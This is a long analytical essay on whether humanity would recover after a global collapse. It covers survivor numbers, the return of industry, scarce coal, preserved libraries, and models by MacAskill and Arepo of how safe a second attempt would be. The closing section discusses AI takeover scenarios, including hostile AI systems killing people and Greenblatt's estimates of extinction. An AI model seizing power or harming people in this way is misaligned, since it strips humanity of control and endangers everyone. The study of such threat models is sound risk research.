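Large groups look dangerous in the table only because their chance of failure is set at 99%, the same as for small groups. Rodriguez thought a group of 10,000 would have at most a 90% chance of dying out, and a group of 100,000 at most 80%. Those figures reduce the chance of human extinction to about 1 in 5,000 if survivors are in groups of 10,000, and 17% if they are in groups of 100,000.

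The result also depends on the groups' fates being independent, as she acknowledged. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some worldwide problem, such as a crop disease or an unexpectedly long winter, makes survival impossible everywhere, and that each group otherwise has a 98.9% chance of dying out. Each group's overall chance of dying out is still 99%, but the chance that all 800 die out is now about 10%, some 300 times higher than if their fates were independent. Splitting the survivors into more groups would not reduce it below 10%.

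Having many groups of survivors protects humanity well against local droughts, floods and epidemics, but not against a threat that reaches everyone, such as an adversary that hunts survivors. Natural threats seem unlikely to wipe out every group, because people with stone tools lived through ice ages on several continents.

Rodriguez guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls below a threshold between 8,000 and 80,000. She also expected later disasters to shrink a population of 800,000 to tens of thousands, which could bring it within that range. She says she spent only about an hour on some of the questions behind these figures.

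A population large enough to avoid inbreeding can still be far too small for industry. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews, the writer Zach Weinersmith says the lowest estimate he found for a Mars settlement that could survive without Earth was 100,000 people. That estimate assumed big advances in robotics, and he thinks the settlement would probably need a million or more. Survivors on Earth would not have to make their own air, but they would need many of the same specialists to produce engines, chemicals and electronics.

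### Whether their descendants would rebuild industry

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that this literature has no standard definition of recovery. In a later draft on rebuilding, Rodriguez took recovery to mean a return to industrial society. She made the pessimistic assumption that the survivors had lost both farming and industry and lived by hunting and gathering.

She expected farming to return quickly wherever the climate allowed it, because peoples in several parts of the world developed it independently after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Industry's return was harder to predict, because industry had arisen independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain.

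The industrial revolution began independently only once, so we can infer little about how likely it was. It may have been bound to happen at some point after people started farming, or Britain may have been extraordinarily lucky. The lack of a second independent case is weak evidence that industrialization was unlikely, because trade and empire already linked the continents and British methods spread before another region had time to develop its own. Anyone who asks the question also lives after an industrial revolution, so they would know of at least one however improbable it had been.

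Some historians think other societies came close to industrializing. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, movable-type printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its iron output soared. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century, when the Song dynasty fell. If China failed to industrialize then only because of bad luck, survivors of a global collapse would have good prospects of industrializing again. But China may have lacked rarer conditions, such as Britain's combination of cheap coal and high wages, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. MacAskill observes in What We Owe The Future that people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 without coming close to industrializing. He still thinks survivors would face fewer barriers than their ancestors did, because they would probably have access to knowledge of industrial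 methods.

Rodriguez assumed that industry had the same chance of starting every year. In her main case, the average wait from the start of farming to the start of industry is 10,000 years, and 90% of waits last between 500 and 30,000 years. Her pessimistic case assumes that industry had only a 10% chance of appearing as early as it did, which makes the average wait about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster or slower survivors would industrialize than their ancestors did.

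| What would differ the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 times |

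Dividing the average waits by these speeds gives 100 to 3,700 years in Rodriguez's main case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic one. Most of the speedup comes from her estimate for institutions and values, which she called very speculative. She reasoned that medieval Europe would have advanced much faster if people had understood the scientific method. Without the factor for institutions and values, the combined speed would be about 0.5 to 9 times that of the survivors' ancestors, so survivors might take longer than their ancestors did.

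The length of the wait matters because something might kill the survivors first. If industry and extinction each have a constant chance of arriving every year, with average waits of T and E years, the chance that industry comes first is:

**R = E / (E + T)**

Rodriguez set E at 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo*, our species and its closest extinct relatives, has survived. Her published range for R runs from 97%, if industry takes an average of 30,000 years to return, to 99.99%, if it takes 100 years. The shorter record of our own species can't rule out a natural extinction rate as high as 1 in 14,000 a year, which would lower R to 32% for an average wait of 30,000 years. The true rate is probably far lower, so this is close to a worst case for natural extinction.

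A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes industry will always return eventually unless people die out first. If there were a 10% chance that survivors could never industrialize, perhaps because fuel was too scarce, R could not exceed 90% no matter how long they had. The figure of 97% to 99.99% is therefore an estimate of how likely people are to survive until industry returns, assuming that it would return given enough time.

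Rodriguez no longer stands by the draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change, but she did not give a revised probability. Severe warming could make farming harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

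### How long rebuilding would take

Jehn estimated that going from hunting and gathering to a modern society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, based on how long each stage took in the past. He allowed about 2,000 years for settled farming to develop, roughly the time it took in the Near East, and about 2,500 more for complex states like medieval England to form. He allowed the remaining 500 for industrialization, which he dated from around 1500, when the share of people working in farming began to fall.

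The figure of 2,500 years comes from a 2024 paper by Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer, who used Seshat, a large database of past societies. As Jehn describes it, they assembled 23 histories of social complexity, each following one region through the successive states that ruled it. Rome's history, for example, runs from the Republic into the Empire, while Egypt's ends as a separate history when Rome conquers it. Complexity typically followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The period of growth lasted about 2,500 years.

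Such a curve can show how long a region takes to become complex once it has started, but not how often regions become complex. Jehn therefore offered his 5,000 years as a typical duration under good conditions, including a stable, warm climate. He thought people would probably regain pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, but was much less sure that they would get any further. His total also combines stages from different societies, since no single society went through all three in the way he describes.

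Jehn's and Rodriguez's estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what survivors would keep. Jehn's total is the time survivors would need to repeat every stage at the historical pace. If they kept farming, the same figures would give about 3,000 years, or about 500 if they also kept writing and organized states. Rodriguez assumed farming would return almost at once, then shortened the wait for industry to allow for books, tools and institutions. Her range is so wide partly because she treated industrialization as a matter of luck, whereas Jehn treated it as a process with a typical length.

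Recovery seems more likely to start with survivors who still farm, since subsistence farmers would be among those best able to survive a collapse. Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought recovery would be even faster than she estimated. One proposed about 200 years, with a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to copy the machines and diagrams left behind by industrial civilization. People who know that aircraft are possible have a strong reason to work toward them and can skip many dead ends. Dartnell makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours, saying that a few well-chosen hints could save hundreds of years of trial and error.

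The number of survivors limits how fast industry could return. A population of 800,000 that grew by 2% a year would reach about 6 million after a century, roughly the population of England in 1750. But these people might be spread over several continents, without the trade that supplied England with cotton and timber. Recovery in two hundred years is plausible if the survivors are 80 million farmers with libraries, but not if they are 800,000 people in scattered bands.

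### Coal, scrap metal and books

Britain industrialized with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the easiest coal to reach. A Happier World warns that if coal becomes hard to get, 80 million survivors would have an "incredibly hard time" industrializing, and gives this as an extra reason to close coal plants quickly.

Rodriguez was more optimistic. In 2018 one surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what Great Britain mined in 1850. Survivors could reach this kind of coal without digging deep shafts. But the mine needs enormous machines and long railways to produce that much, and it would help only if it still held coal when the collapse came. Survivors far from such a mine would also need a way to transport the coal.

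Charcoal, made by heating wood with little air, can replace coal in many uses, including smelting iron, but producing it takes a lot of land. If a hectare of managed woodland yields about one ton of charcoal a year, replacing Britain's 50 million tons of coal would take 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, so a small surviving population would have enough wood in total, but a large ironworks would soon use up the wood nearby and have to haul more from farther away.

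Wind and water could also supply some power. According to Rodriguez, researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The average American uses about 90,000, counting all forms of energy. Survivors could live on far less, and hydroelectric dams produce much more than windmills. But making steel, bricks and cement takes a great deal of heat.

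The main dispute is whether expensive energy would prevent recovery or only slow it. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, an organization that plans how to feed people after global catastrophes, commented on Rodriguez's draft that output might never grow faster than population. Each gain would then go to feeding more people, and incomes would stay near subsistence, as Malthus described. In that case, scarce coal would lower R as well as delay recovery. If survivors had fewer children as they became better off, as people in industrial countries have done, they might escape this trap even with slow growth. Scarce resources could also slow progress after industry returned.

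Using metals doesn't destroy them. Miners have exhausted many rich ores, but the metal is now in cars, bridges and buildings, already refined. Melting it down would take survivors much less effort than smelting ore. Rodriguez, drawing on Dartnell's book, describes a machinist who in the 1980s built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Salvaged parts would be even more useful than scrap metal. Toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement to make the first precise metal screws, but a survivor who found one could use it to cut more.

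Some other materials would be harder to obtain than they were the first time. The chemical industry needs sulfur to make sulfuric acid, and people have already mined most of the sulfur in easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, but only with more advanced chemistry. Much of the phosphorus in fertilizer has washed away, though crushed bones could supply small farms.

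Books might be survivors' greatest advantage. The world has about 2.6 million libraries. According to What We Owe The Future, at least 230,000 are in countries that have no defense alliance with a nuclear power, so many should escape even a major nuclear war. Rodriguez counted about 80,000 in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare, where paper can last for centuries. A survivor who read that germs cause disease, or that crop rotation restores soil, could apply that knowledge immediately.

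Other skills are hard to learn from a page or even from a working example. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete and did not recover it until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. The people of one group of Pacific islands forgot how to build seagoing canoes and could no longer leave. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills this way. Most pupils turn out less skilled than their teacher. In a large population a few surpass the teacher and the craft improves, but a small population may go a generation without a pupil who does.

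Rebuilding would therefore become harder the longer it was delayed. Scrap rusts, paper rots, and languages change until old books are hard to read, while coal takes millions of years to form again. People who began rebuilding within a century could use most of what industrial civilization left behind to make up for the missing coal, but after several thousand years much less of it would remain.

### Estimates of the recovery probability

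*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) presents the most detailed recent model of collapse and recovery. It simulates ten possible futures for civilization over 1,000 years but doesn't estimate R. In each future, civilization draws on a stock of resources and collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a set time and restarts with part of its original resources.

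In one future, civilization starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. It is then dormant for about 100 years and restarts with a tenth of its original stock, enough for 24 more years. As this cycle repeats, civilization is active for about 38% of the thousand years. Across the ten futures, the share ranges from 38% to 100%.

Blanco and colleagues built their model so that every collapse ends in recovery, and they state that the values governing recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They found that the rate at which civilization used its resources and the amount it regained after a collapse usually affected the results more than the length of the dormant period. But they counted a civilization as active whenever it had any resources left, however little technology it had kept, so the share of time spent active is a poor guide to whether industry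 would return.

Most direct judgments of R are optimistic, but few include numbers. A Happier World considers recovery likely even if 99% of people die, but thinks it could take centuries. That would leave about as many people as were alive in 2500 BCE. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill passes on an objection to this comparison from the researcher Matthew van der Merwe, that a healthy six-year-old may weigh 20 kilograms, but an adult whose weight fell to 20 kilograms would die. Similarly, a society that collapsed to its size in 2500 BCE may be less able to survive than the one that grew to that size.

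Haydn Belfield gave the main conclusion of his 2023 book chapter on collapse and recovery in a comment on A Happier World's video. He thinks a collapse is unlikely to cause extinction or permanently prevent civilization from recovering, but he can't rule out either. In a comment on Rodriguez's draft, Denkenberger guessed that global catastrophes of this kind reduce humanity's long-term potential by on the order of 10%. His guess covers both failure to recover and worse values after recovery, so it corresponds to an R × s of about 0.9, where s is the recovered civilization's prospects relative to the original's. If s is at most 1, his R must be at least about 90%.

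These people have read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers. The possibility of a permanent obstacle also makes 90% easier to defend than 99%. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 95% if survivors can reach enough coal and 70% if they can't. If both situations are equally likely, R is about 83%. If a war left only 800,000 people, they might also die out before they could rebuild. A 15% chance of that would lower R to about 70%.

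## Whether a second attempt would have the same chance of success

If people rebuilt industry after a global collapse, their descendants could again make nuclear weapons, engineer pathogens and build advanced AI. Humanity has been able to wreck its own civilization since about 1945, and it has not yet reached existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low and stays low. Philosophers call the period between these two points the "time of perils". A civilization that collapses before it is secure and then rebuilds has to go through that period again.

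The long-run harm from a collapse depends on both the recovery probability, R, and the second-attempt ratio, s, which compares the rebuilt civilization's prospects with the original's. This ratio could be close to zero even after a full recovery because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people could recover from a collapse and still be permanently disempowered. Researchers have written much more about R than about s, so most figures for s come from simple models and guesses.

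### A model of repeated attempts

MacAskill published one such model in December 2025. In it, each attempt to get through the time of perils can end in three ways. It ends in an existential catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, there is a probability q of a catastrophic setback, which sets civilization's technology back at least 100 years and forces it to start again. Otherwise, civilization reaches existential security.

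Let E be the chance that an existential catastrophe happens eventually. If every attempt has the same p and q, a setback puts civilization back where it began, facing the same E. So E equals p + (1 − p) × q × E, and solving for E gives:

**E = p / (1 − (1 − p) × q)**

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the total existential risk over the next century is about 1 in 6, or 17%. If q is 10%, E is about 18.5%. The possibility of setbacks adds only 1.5 percentage points because civilization would make just 1.09 attempts on average.

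MacAskill's formula assumes that survivors always rebuild. If they rebuild only 90% of the time, and failing to rebuild also counts as an existential catastrophe, E rises to 19.3%.

Setbacks can matter much more to the estimated risk from a single danger. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance that a nuclear war sets civilization back after it has built superintelligent AI, and a 10% existential risk in the next attempt. Multiplying these adds 0.5 percentage points, which makes the total six times Ord's figure.

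He also found that lowering q helps more than lowering p by the same small amount only if p × (1 − p) is greater than 1 − q. With p at 17%, q would have to be above 86%, and even with p at 50%, it would have to be above 75%. This is because p applies to every attempt, while q matters only by adding attempts. In the example where p is 17% and q is 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces E by 1.1 points, while lowering q by one point reduces it by less than 0.2. This comparison leaves out how hard each reduction would be to achieve.

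MacAskill considers setbacks that happen after people have built superintelligent AI and kept it under control. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could cause one, and so could an attempted AI takeover that people defeat but lose their power grids in the process. He also describes a slower setback, in which people ban advanced AI after several close calls, and falling birth rates then leave too few workers to keep complex industries going.

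One objection is that superintelligent AI under human control would prevent such disasters. A commenter on MacAskill's draft thought 10% was too high for q, because robots don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and a few machines could preserve the skills of almost every profession. MacAskill's reply to this kind of argument is that several rival powers might control such AI for decades, and that it could make weapons cheaper as well as improve defenses. His 10% is an illustration, and nobody has good evidence for a particular figure.

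### Why the timing of a setback matters

MacAskill's assumption that each attempt carries equal risk has another consequence for s. The AI transition is the period in which people first build AI more capable than themselves. Let p now be the chance that this transition alone ends in existential catastrophe, and let h be the chance that a civilization that survives it goes on to have a good long-run future.

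| When the setback happens | Chance of a good future just before it | Chance after recovery | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI transition | (1 − p) × h | (1 − p) × h | 1 |
| Just after a survived transition | h | (1 − p) × h | 1 − p |

A civilization that collapses just after the transition has to face the danger a second time, while one that collapses before it loses no progress against the danger because it had not yet faced it. Ord put the existential risk from AI at about 10%, so s is about 0.9 for the late collapse. If R is also 0.9, the relative long-run loss is 10% for the early collapse and 19% for the late one.

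The late setback is also measured against a larger loss, because a civilization that has survived the transition has better prospects to lose. In absolute terms, the late setback is slightly more than twice as bad as the early one.

The second row of the table treats the danger as a matter of chance, like a roll of dice. Another commenter on MacAskill's draft pointed out that it might instead depend on a fixed fact that people don't yet know. Alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend, may be easy or hard. If people have managed it once, that is evidence that it is easy, and their descendants would probably manage it again.

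A mixture of the two is more plausible. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy, with a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard, with an 82% risk. The overall risk is 10%. A civilization that survives can be 98% confident that alignment is easy, so its risk in a second transition is only 3.6%, and s is 0.96 instead of 0.9. Survival would be weaker evidence if the second civilization built its AI differently. We could also learn little from it about engineered pandemics, where MacAskill thinks chance plays a larger part.

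The risk could also change between attempts. If it is p₁ the first time and p₂ the second, s is (1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁) for a setback before the transition and 1 − p₂ for one just after it. MacAskill thinks the second risk would probably be higher. He believes today's society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, and that a society picked at random would do worse. In his illustration, the risk is 5% now and 20% in a second attempt, so s is 0.84 for a setback before the transition and 0.80 for one just after it.

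Someone who thinks today's society is unusually reckless would reach the opposite conclusion. If the risk were 30% now and 20% after a collapse before the transition, s would be 1.14. Some people worried about AI have argued that a severe shock could improve humanity's odds because a poorer world could afford fewer large AI projects. But the gain in this example would disappear if R were below 0.875, and the formula doesn't count deaths from the collapse.

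Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on MacAskill's draft, questioned the 100-year threshold. He thought that losing even ten years could make civilization repeat much of the time of perils, and that setbacks of this size are more likely than longer ones. Another comment suggested replacing the threshold with the question of whether the catastrophe destroys all the aligned superintelligent AI.

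Shorter setbacks would probably each be less dangerous, because most of the researchers and their records would still exist. But if they are more likely than long ones, they could add as much existential risk in total. For example, a 20% chance of a short setback followed by a 5% existential risk adds about one percentage point, the same as a 10% chance of a long setback followed by a 10% risk.

### A slower attempt with fewer resources

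MacAskill's model counts risk per attempt, however long the attempt takes. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, the pseudonymous writer Arepo counts it per year instead. Success here means settling other star systems before another collapse. If the yearly risk of collapse is r and the time of perils normally lasts N years, the second civilization's chance is:

**Success = (1 − r)^(N × friction)**

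Friction is how many times longer progress takes than it did for the first civilization. Arepo expects it to be above 1 because each civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach. Each later collapse multiplies the time by this factor again.

In Arepo's main example, r is 0.1% and N is 120 years. Today's civilization has survived 80 of those years, so it has 40 left and a 96% chance of success. A second civilization with friction of 16 would need 1,920 years and have a 15% chance. Arepo concludes that the collapse is 0.84 times as bad as extinction (96 minus 15, divided by 96).

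This figure combines two separate losses. Even if friction were 1, the second civilization would have to survive all 120 years, including the 80 that today's civilization has already survived. Its chance of success would be 89%, a loss of about 8%. The rest of the loss from extinction, about three quarters of it, comes entirely from the assumption that progress would be 16 times slower.

The table below separates the two effects for the three levels of yearly risk that Arepo considers. Each figure is the loss from one collapse as a share of the loss from extinction, assuming that survivors rebuild.

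| Yearly risk of collapse | Friction of 1 (restart only) | Friction of 1.4 | Friction of 4 | Friction of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 12% | 36% | 85% |
| 0.3% | 21% | 32% | 73% | Over 99% |
| 1.6% | 72% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At a yearly risk of 1.6%, having to go through the dangerous period again from the beginning is enough to destroy most of civilization's prospects, even without a shortage of resources. Arepo derived this figure from Cold War near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even, and one officer on a Soviet submarine refused to agree to a nuclear launch. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report an apparent American attack, which was a false alarm. Arepo assigned rough odds to each case and got a 35% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80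 years, or a yearly risk of 1.3%, then raised the yearly risk to 1.6% to allow for other dangers.

But a nuclear war in 1962 might not have caused a global collapse, so 1.6% is probably too high for this model. The lower figures, 0.1% and 0.3%, come from published forecasts, and they make the result depend much more on friction.

Arepo based the values for friction loosely on how much energy different sources yield for the energy people put into them. Friction of 4 might describe a world that still had a few fossil fuels and some nuclear power. Friction of 16 might describe one that had to get most of its energy from solar power no more efficient than today's. Arepo doubts that anyone can estimate friction even to within a factor of ten.

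Scrap metal would help a second civilization, but Arepo expects the benefit to fade. If people recycle the metal once a decade and lose 5% each time, about half is gone after 130 years. Much of the unused metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years. A second civilization that started quickly could therefore rebuild fairly easily, while a third might have little scrap left.

Blanco and colleagues found a related pattern in one of their simulated futures. When a civilization regained 15% or less of its original resources after a collapse, it went through three cycles of collapse and recovery in 1,000 years. When it regained more, it went through two, and each period of growth lasted longer. This result largely follows from the model's assumptions.

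Arepo's example also leaves out any attempts after the second. In this model, a civilization that fails has collapsed again, and the survivors could make another attempt. If friction multiplied by 16 each time, a third attempt would take more than 30,000 years and have almost no chance of success. But the easiest resources can run out only once, so friction might stay at 16. If survivors then rebuilt after 90% of later collapses, the eventual chance of success would be 63%, more than four times the 15% in the example. The loss, compared with today's prospects on the same assumptions, would be about 36%.

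The yearly risk might also change. A society with little spare energy might be unable to build large nuclear arsenals, or it might inherit working weapons before it had institutions to control them.

A larger problem is the assumption that slower progress always means more danger. That assumption fits nuclear war, which could break out in any year the weapons exist. It fits AI less well if most of the danger comes when people first build systems more capable than themselves. A civilization that took 16 times as long to reach that point would still face the danger once, perhaps with more time to prepare. AI could also shorten the time of perils to much less than 120 years. Arepo accepts that the argument would be irrelevant if such AI arrived within about a decade and then either killed everyone or solved all of humanity's other problems.

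### Lost and preserved knowledge of alignment

A second civilization would face a smaller risk from AI if it knew how the first had dealt with that risk. MacAskill expects most of this knowledge to disappear in a collapse. Nearly all alignment research exists only in digital form. Solid-state drives can start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives last longer, but their moving parts wear out. Even an intact copy of an aligned AI system would be useless without compatible chips and software. Much of the field's skill also exists only in the heads of a few researchers.

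Others who read his draft were more optimistic. Copying a file takes almost no effort, so research could survive by moving from one device to another, as long as people somewhere could still make or repair computers. One commenter thought the most important ideas would fit into a small book. Matt Putz argued that people would have a huge economic incentive to study the earlier civilization, because anyone who knew which technologies would work could get rich. They might put great effort into reading old hard drives. They would also know that their predecessors had built very advanced AI, which could lead governments to take the subject seriously sooner.

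The same incentive would help people build dangerous AI faster. Knowing that neural networks work would save them decades of trying other methods. The value of s therefore depends on whether they recover more knowledge about making AI safe than about making it powerful. These kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate, since researchers now align AI partly with reinforcement learning, a training method that also makes systems more capable. If successful alignment relies on such methods, anyone able to rebuild the AI would probably rediscover much of what they needed to control it.

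People can prepare for this cheaply. *Announcing the EA Archive*, an online discussion of long-term storage, names two organizations that already keep archives meant to survive disasters: the Arctic World Archive in Svalbard, Norway, and the Arch Mission Foundation, which has placed one on the Moon. The discussion favors paper, which is cheap, long-lasting, and readable without equipment. Another proposal would send kits of printed alignment research to volunteers around the world and set up refuges where researchers could keep working. One supporter of such plans warned that an archive of everything could lead the next civilization into the same kind of catastrophe, so someone would have to choose what to leave out.

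Better knowledge can raise s only by as much as it lowers p₂. If a collapse comes after a society has survived the transition, and the second risk is 10% without preserved knowledge, perfect knowledge raises s from 0.9 to 1. If the risk is 50%, it raises s from 0.5 to 1. An archive is therefore most valuable if alignment is difficult but a successful method can be written down. If the collapse comes before the transition, survivors would inherit only unfinished research, because nobody would yet have shown which methods work on AI more capable than people.

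### How long people would stay cautious

Survivors of a catastrophe might build AI more carefully, particularly if AI had caused it. Studies of floods give some idea of how long such caution lasts. *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?* (Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka, 2019) examined 1,293 settlements founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries, during which seven extreme floods struck the Vltava river region. It compared how high above the nearest river people built in the 25 years before each flood and in the two 25-year generations after it.

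In the first generation after a flood, people founded new settlements on higher ground. In the second, they returned to about the same height as before the flood. Fanta and colleagues concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. However, the increase in settlement height after each flood was greater in the comparison region outside the Vltava area than inside it, which makes it less certain that memory of the floods caused the change. People may also have remembered the danger but decided that being near water was worth the risk, especially as the population grew and safe land became scarce.

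*The Value of Empirical Data*, which fits a mathematical model to the flood record of Dresden, Germany, also suggests that caution fades. In the model, awareness of the risk halves about every 17 years without a flood, and preparedness halves every 34.5 years. Both had fallen almost to zero by 2002, when the city had its first flood in more than 50 years. At the model's rate, 13% of the preparedness that followed a catastrophe would remain after a century, and about 0.2% after three.

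Physical reminders may preserve a memory for longer. Of the 16 floods that *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies, only one, the Magdalena Flood, stayed in public memory. The study suggests this may be because people in German towns put up flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings. Chroniclers may also have made it famous by concentrating on a single disaster. After a global collapse, ruined cities would remind survivors of what had happened, but ruins alone wouldn't explain which technology had been dangerous or how to make it safer.

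If caution about AI fades as quickly as caution about floods, it would help most after the shorter setbacks that concern Cotton-Barratt. People who had lost ten years of progress would remember the disaster when they next built advanced AI, but those who needed several centuries to rebuild industry would know about it only from books. Those books might persuade them, but MacAskill doubts that warnings last that long. He does not think the 1918 influenza pandemic made people better prepared for Covid-19. One commenter disagreed, pointing to how quickly scientists developed Covid vaccines.

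### Values after a collapse

A second civilization might avoid catastrophe and still have a worse future, for example because a dictatorship controlled its most powerful AI. Let v be the chance that a surviving second civilization has a good future, divided by the same chance for the first. The ratio for a setback before the AI transition then becomes:

**s = v × (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁)**

With MacAskill's risks of 5% and 20%, a v of 0.8 would lower s from 0.84 to 0.67, and a v of 1.2 would raise it to just over 1. Moderate differences in values could therefore matter as much as large differences in the risk from AI.

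MacAskill leans toward thinking v is below 1. He considers today's world unusually liberal and democratic compared with other societies that could have had the same technology, so a civilization that recovered from a collapse would probably be less so. He adds that a world with many independent powers is more likely to suffer a catastrophic war than one under a single government. If worlds with many powers are also more liberal, the civilizations that collapse will tend to be the better ones. But he accepts that this case isn't very strong, and that people may be biased in favor of the values they grew up with.

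A collapse could also interrupt a bad trend. If a dictatorship was about to make its rule permanent with the help of AI, its fall would give people another chance. We can't tell from past disasters which effect would be more common. After the Black Death, serfdom declined in western Europe but later tightened in the east. The survivors of a modern collapse could have more freedom or less, depending on who controlled food, weapons and movement in the first years.

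### Estimates of the second attempt's prospects

Arepo has also built two calculators that combine R and s. Users enter the chances of moving between stages of civilization, from preindustrial life through the time of perils to settlements on other planets and finally around other stars, and the calculators give the chance of ever reaching the last stage. The simple one assumes that a civilization at a given stage has the same chances however many collapses came before it. The full one has about 65 settings, which allow the risks to grow with technology and the odds to worsen after each collapse.

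Arepo ran the full calculator with pessimistic and optimistic inputs, and Denkenberger supplied his own inputs. The table below shows the resulting long-run loss from falling back to an earlier stage, as a share of the loss from extinction.

| Inputs | Fall to preindustrial technology | Fall to early industrial technology |
|---|---|---|
| Arepo, pessimistic | 44% | 35% |
| Arepo, optimistic | 17% | 2% |
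| Denkenberger | 27% | 9% |

Subtracting each loss from 100% gives R × s. For Denkenberger, this is 0.73 after a fall to preindustrial technology and 0.91 after a fall to early industry. Since R can't be above 1, these are the lowest values of s that his inputs allow. Arepo's pessimistic inputs, which are closer to Arepo's best guess, allow s to be as low as 0.56 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

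Arepo says that such inputs are guesses. The calculators have no stage for the AI transition, so they can't show whether a collapse came before or after it. If most of the risk in the time of perils comes from AI, these figures could overstate the loss from an early collapse and understate the loss from one just after humanity survives the transition.

Vasco Grilo, who has published his own estimates of catastrophic risks, objected that the calculators address a problem too unlikely to matter. He estimated a chance of about 3 in a million that the climatic effects of nuclear war will kill half of all people before 2050. He also argued that if one catastrophe severe enough to end civilization is extremely unlikely, the chance of two is small enough to ignore.

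The first argument is about how often collapses happen, so it doesn't affect s, which describes what happens after one. The second assumes that a collapse doesn't make the next catastrophe more likely, but scarcer resources or surviving weapons might make it so. Grilo's very low estimates also exclude advanced AI. MacAskill's argument requires only one unlikely setback, followed by a second AI transition that could be as dangerous as the first.

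Grilo's other objection is that even the loss from human extinction might not be permanent, because another intelligent species could evolve. He estimated an average wait of 132 million years by doubling the 66 million years since the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the chance that no such species appears in time would be 0.05%. Extinction would then do far less lasting damage than the formula for relative long-run loss assumes, unless the new species had much worse prospects than humans.

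Arepo replied that the Earth may remain suitable for intelligent life for only another 100 to 500 million years. That would raise the chance of failure under Grilo's method to 47% for the shorter period and 2% for the longer one. Human intelligence may also have been an evolutionary accident, in which case we can infer little about the average wait from one past interval. Grilo makes an exception for extinction caused by a rogue AI, which he thinks would not let another species take control.

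## How many people would survive an AI catastrophe

The recovery probability, R, and the second-attempt ratio, s, describe what happens after a catastrophe ends with some people still alive. An AI catastrophe might kill everyone, or it might never end for the survivors. The table sorts possible AI catastrophes by what they leave behind.

| Outcome | Who is alive | Who holds power | Does the danger end? |
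|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic or war | Probably most people, possibly far fewer | People | Yes, as after past plagues and wars |
| Failed AI takeover | Anything from nearly everyone to a small minority | People | Yes, if no hostile AI is still running |
| AI takeover with survivors | Anything from nearly everyone to a small minority | AI systems | Only if the AI systems leave people alone |
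| Extinction | Nobody | AI systems, or nobody | No one is left to endanger |

An AI-assisted pandemic or war is unlikely to kill everyone unless someone sets out to do so. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They judged it extremely hard, though not impossible. Setting off all the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, about as many as in Rodriguez's smallest case. Vermeer's team also concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because something would have to keep acting against the survivors after society had begun to collapse.

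A failed takeover could kill more people than a successful one. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that weaker AI systems are more likely to kill a large share of people, because they would find it harder to secure power while their opponents were alive. If many different AI systems were out of control, it would also be more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass death. Survivors who defeated such a system would be in much the same position as survivors of a terrible war.

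### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if the AI changes them without their consent into someone very different. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he gives a figure for each step, so readers can see which ones matter.

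| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AI systems that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of very many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

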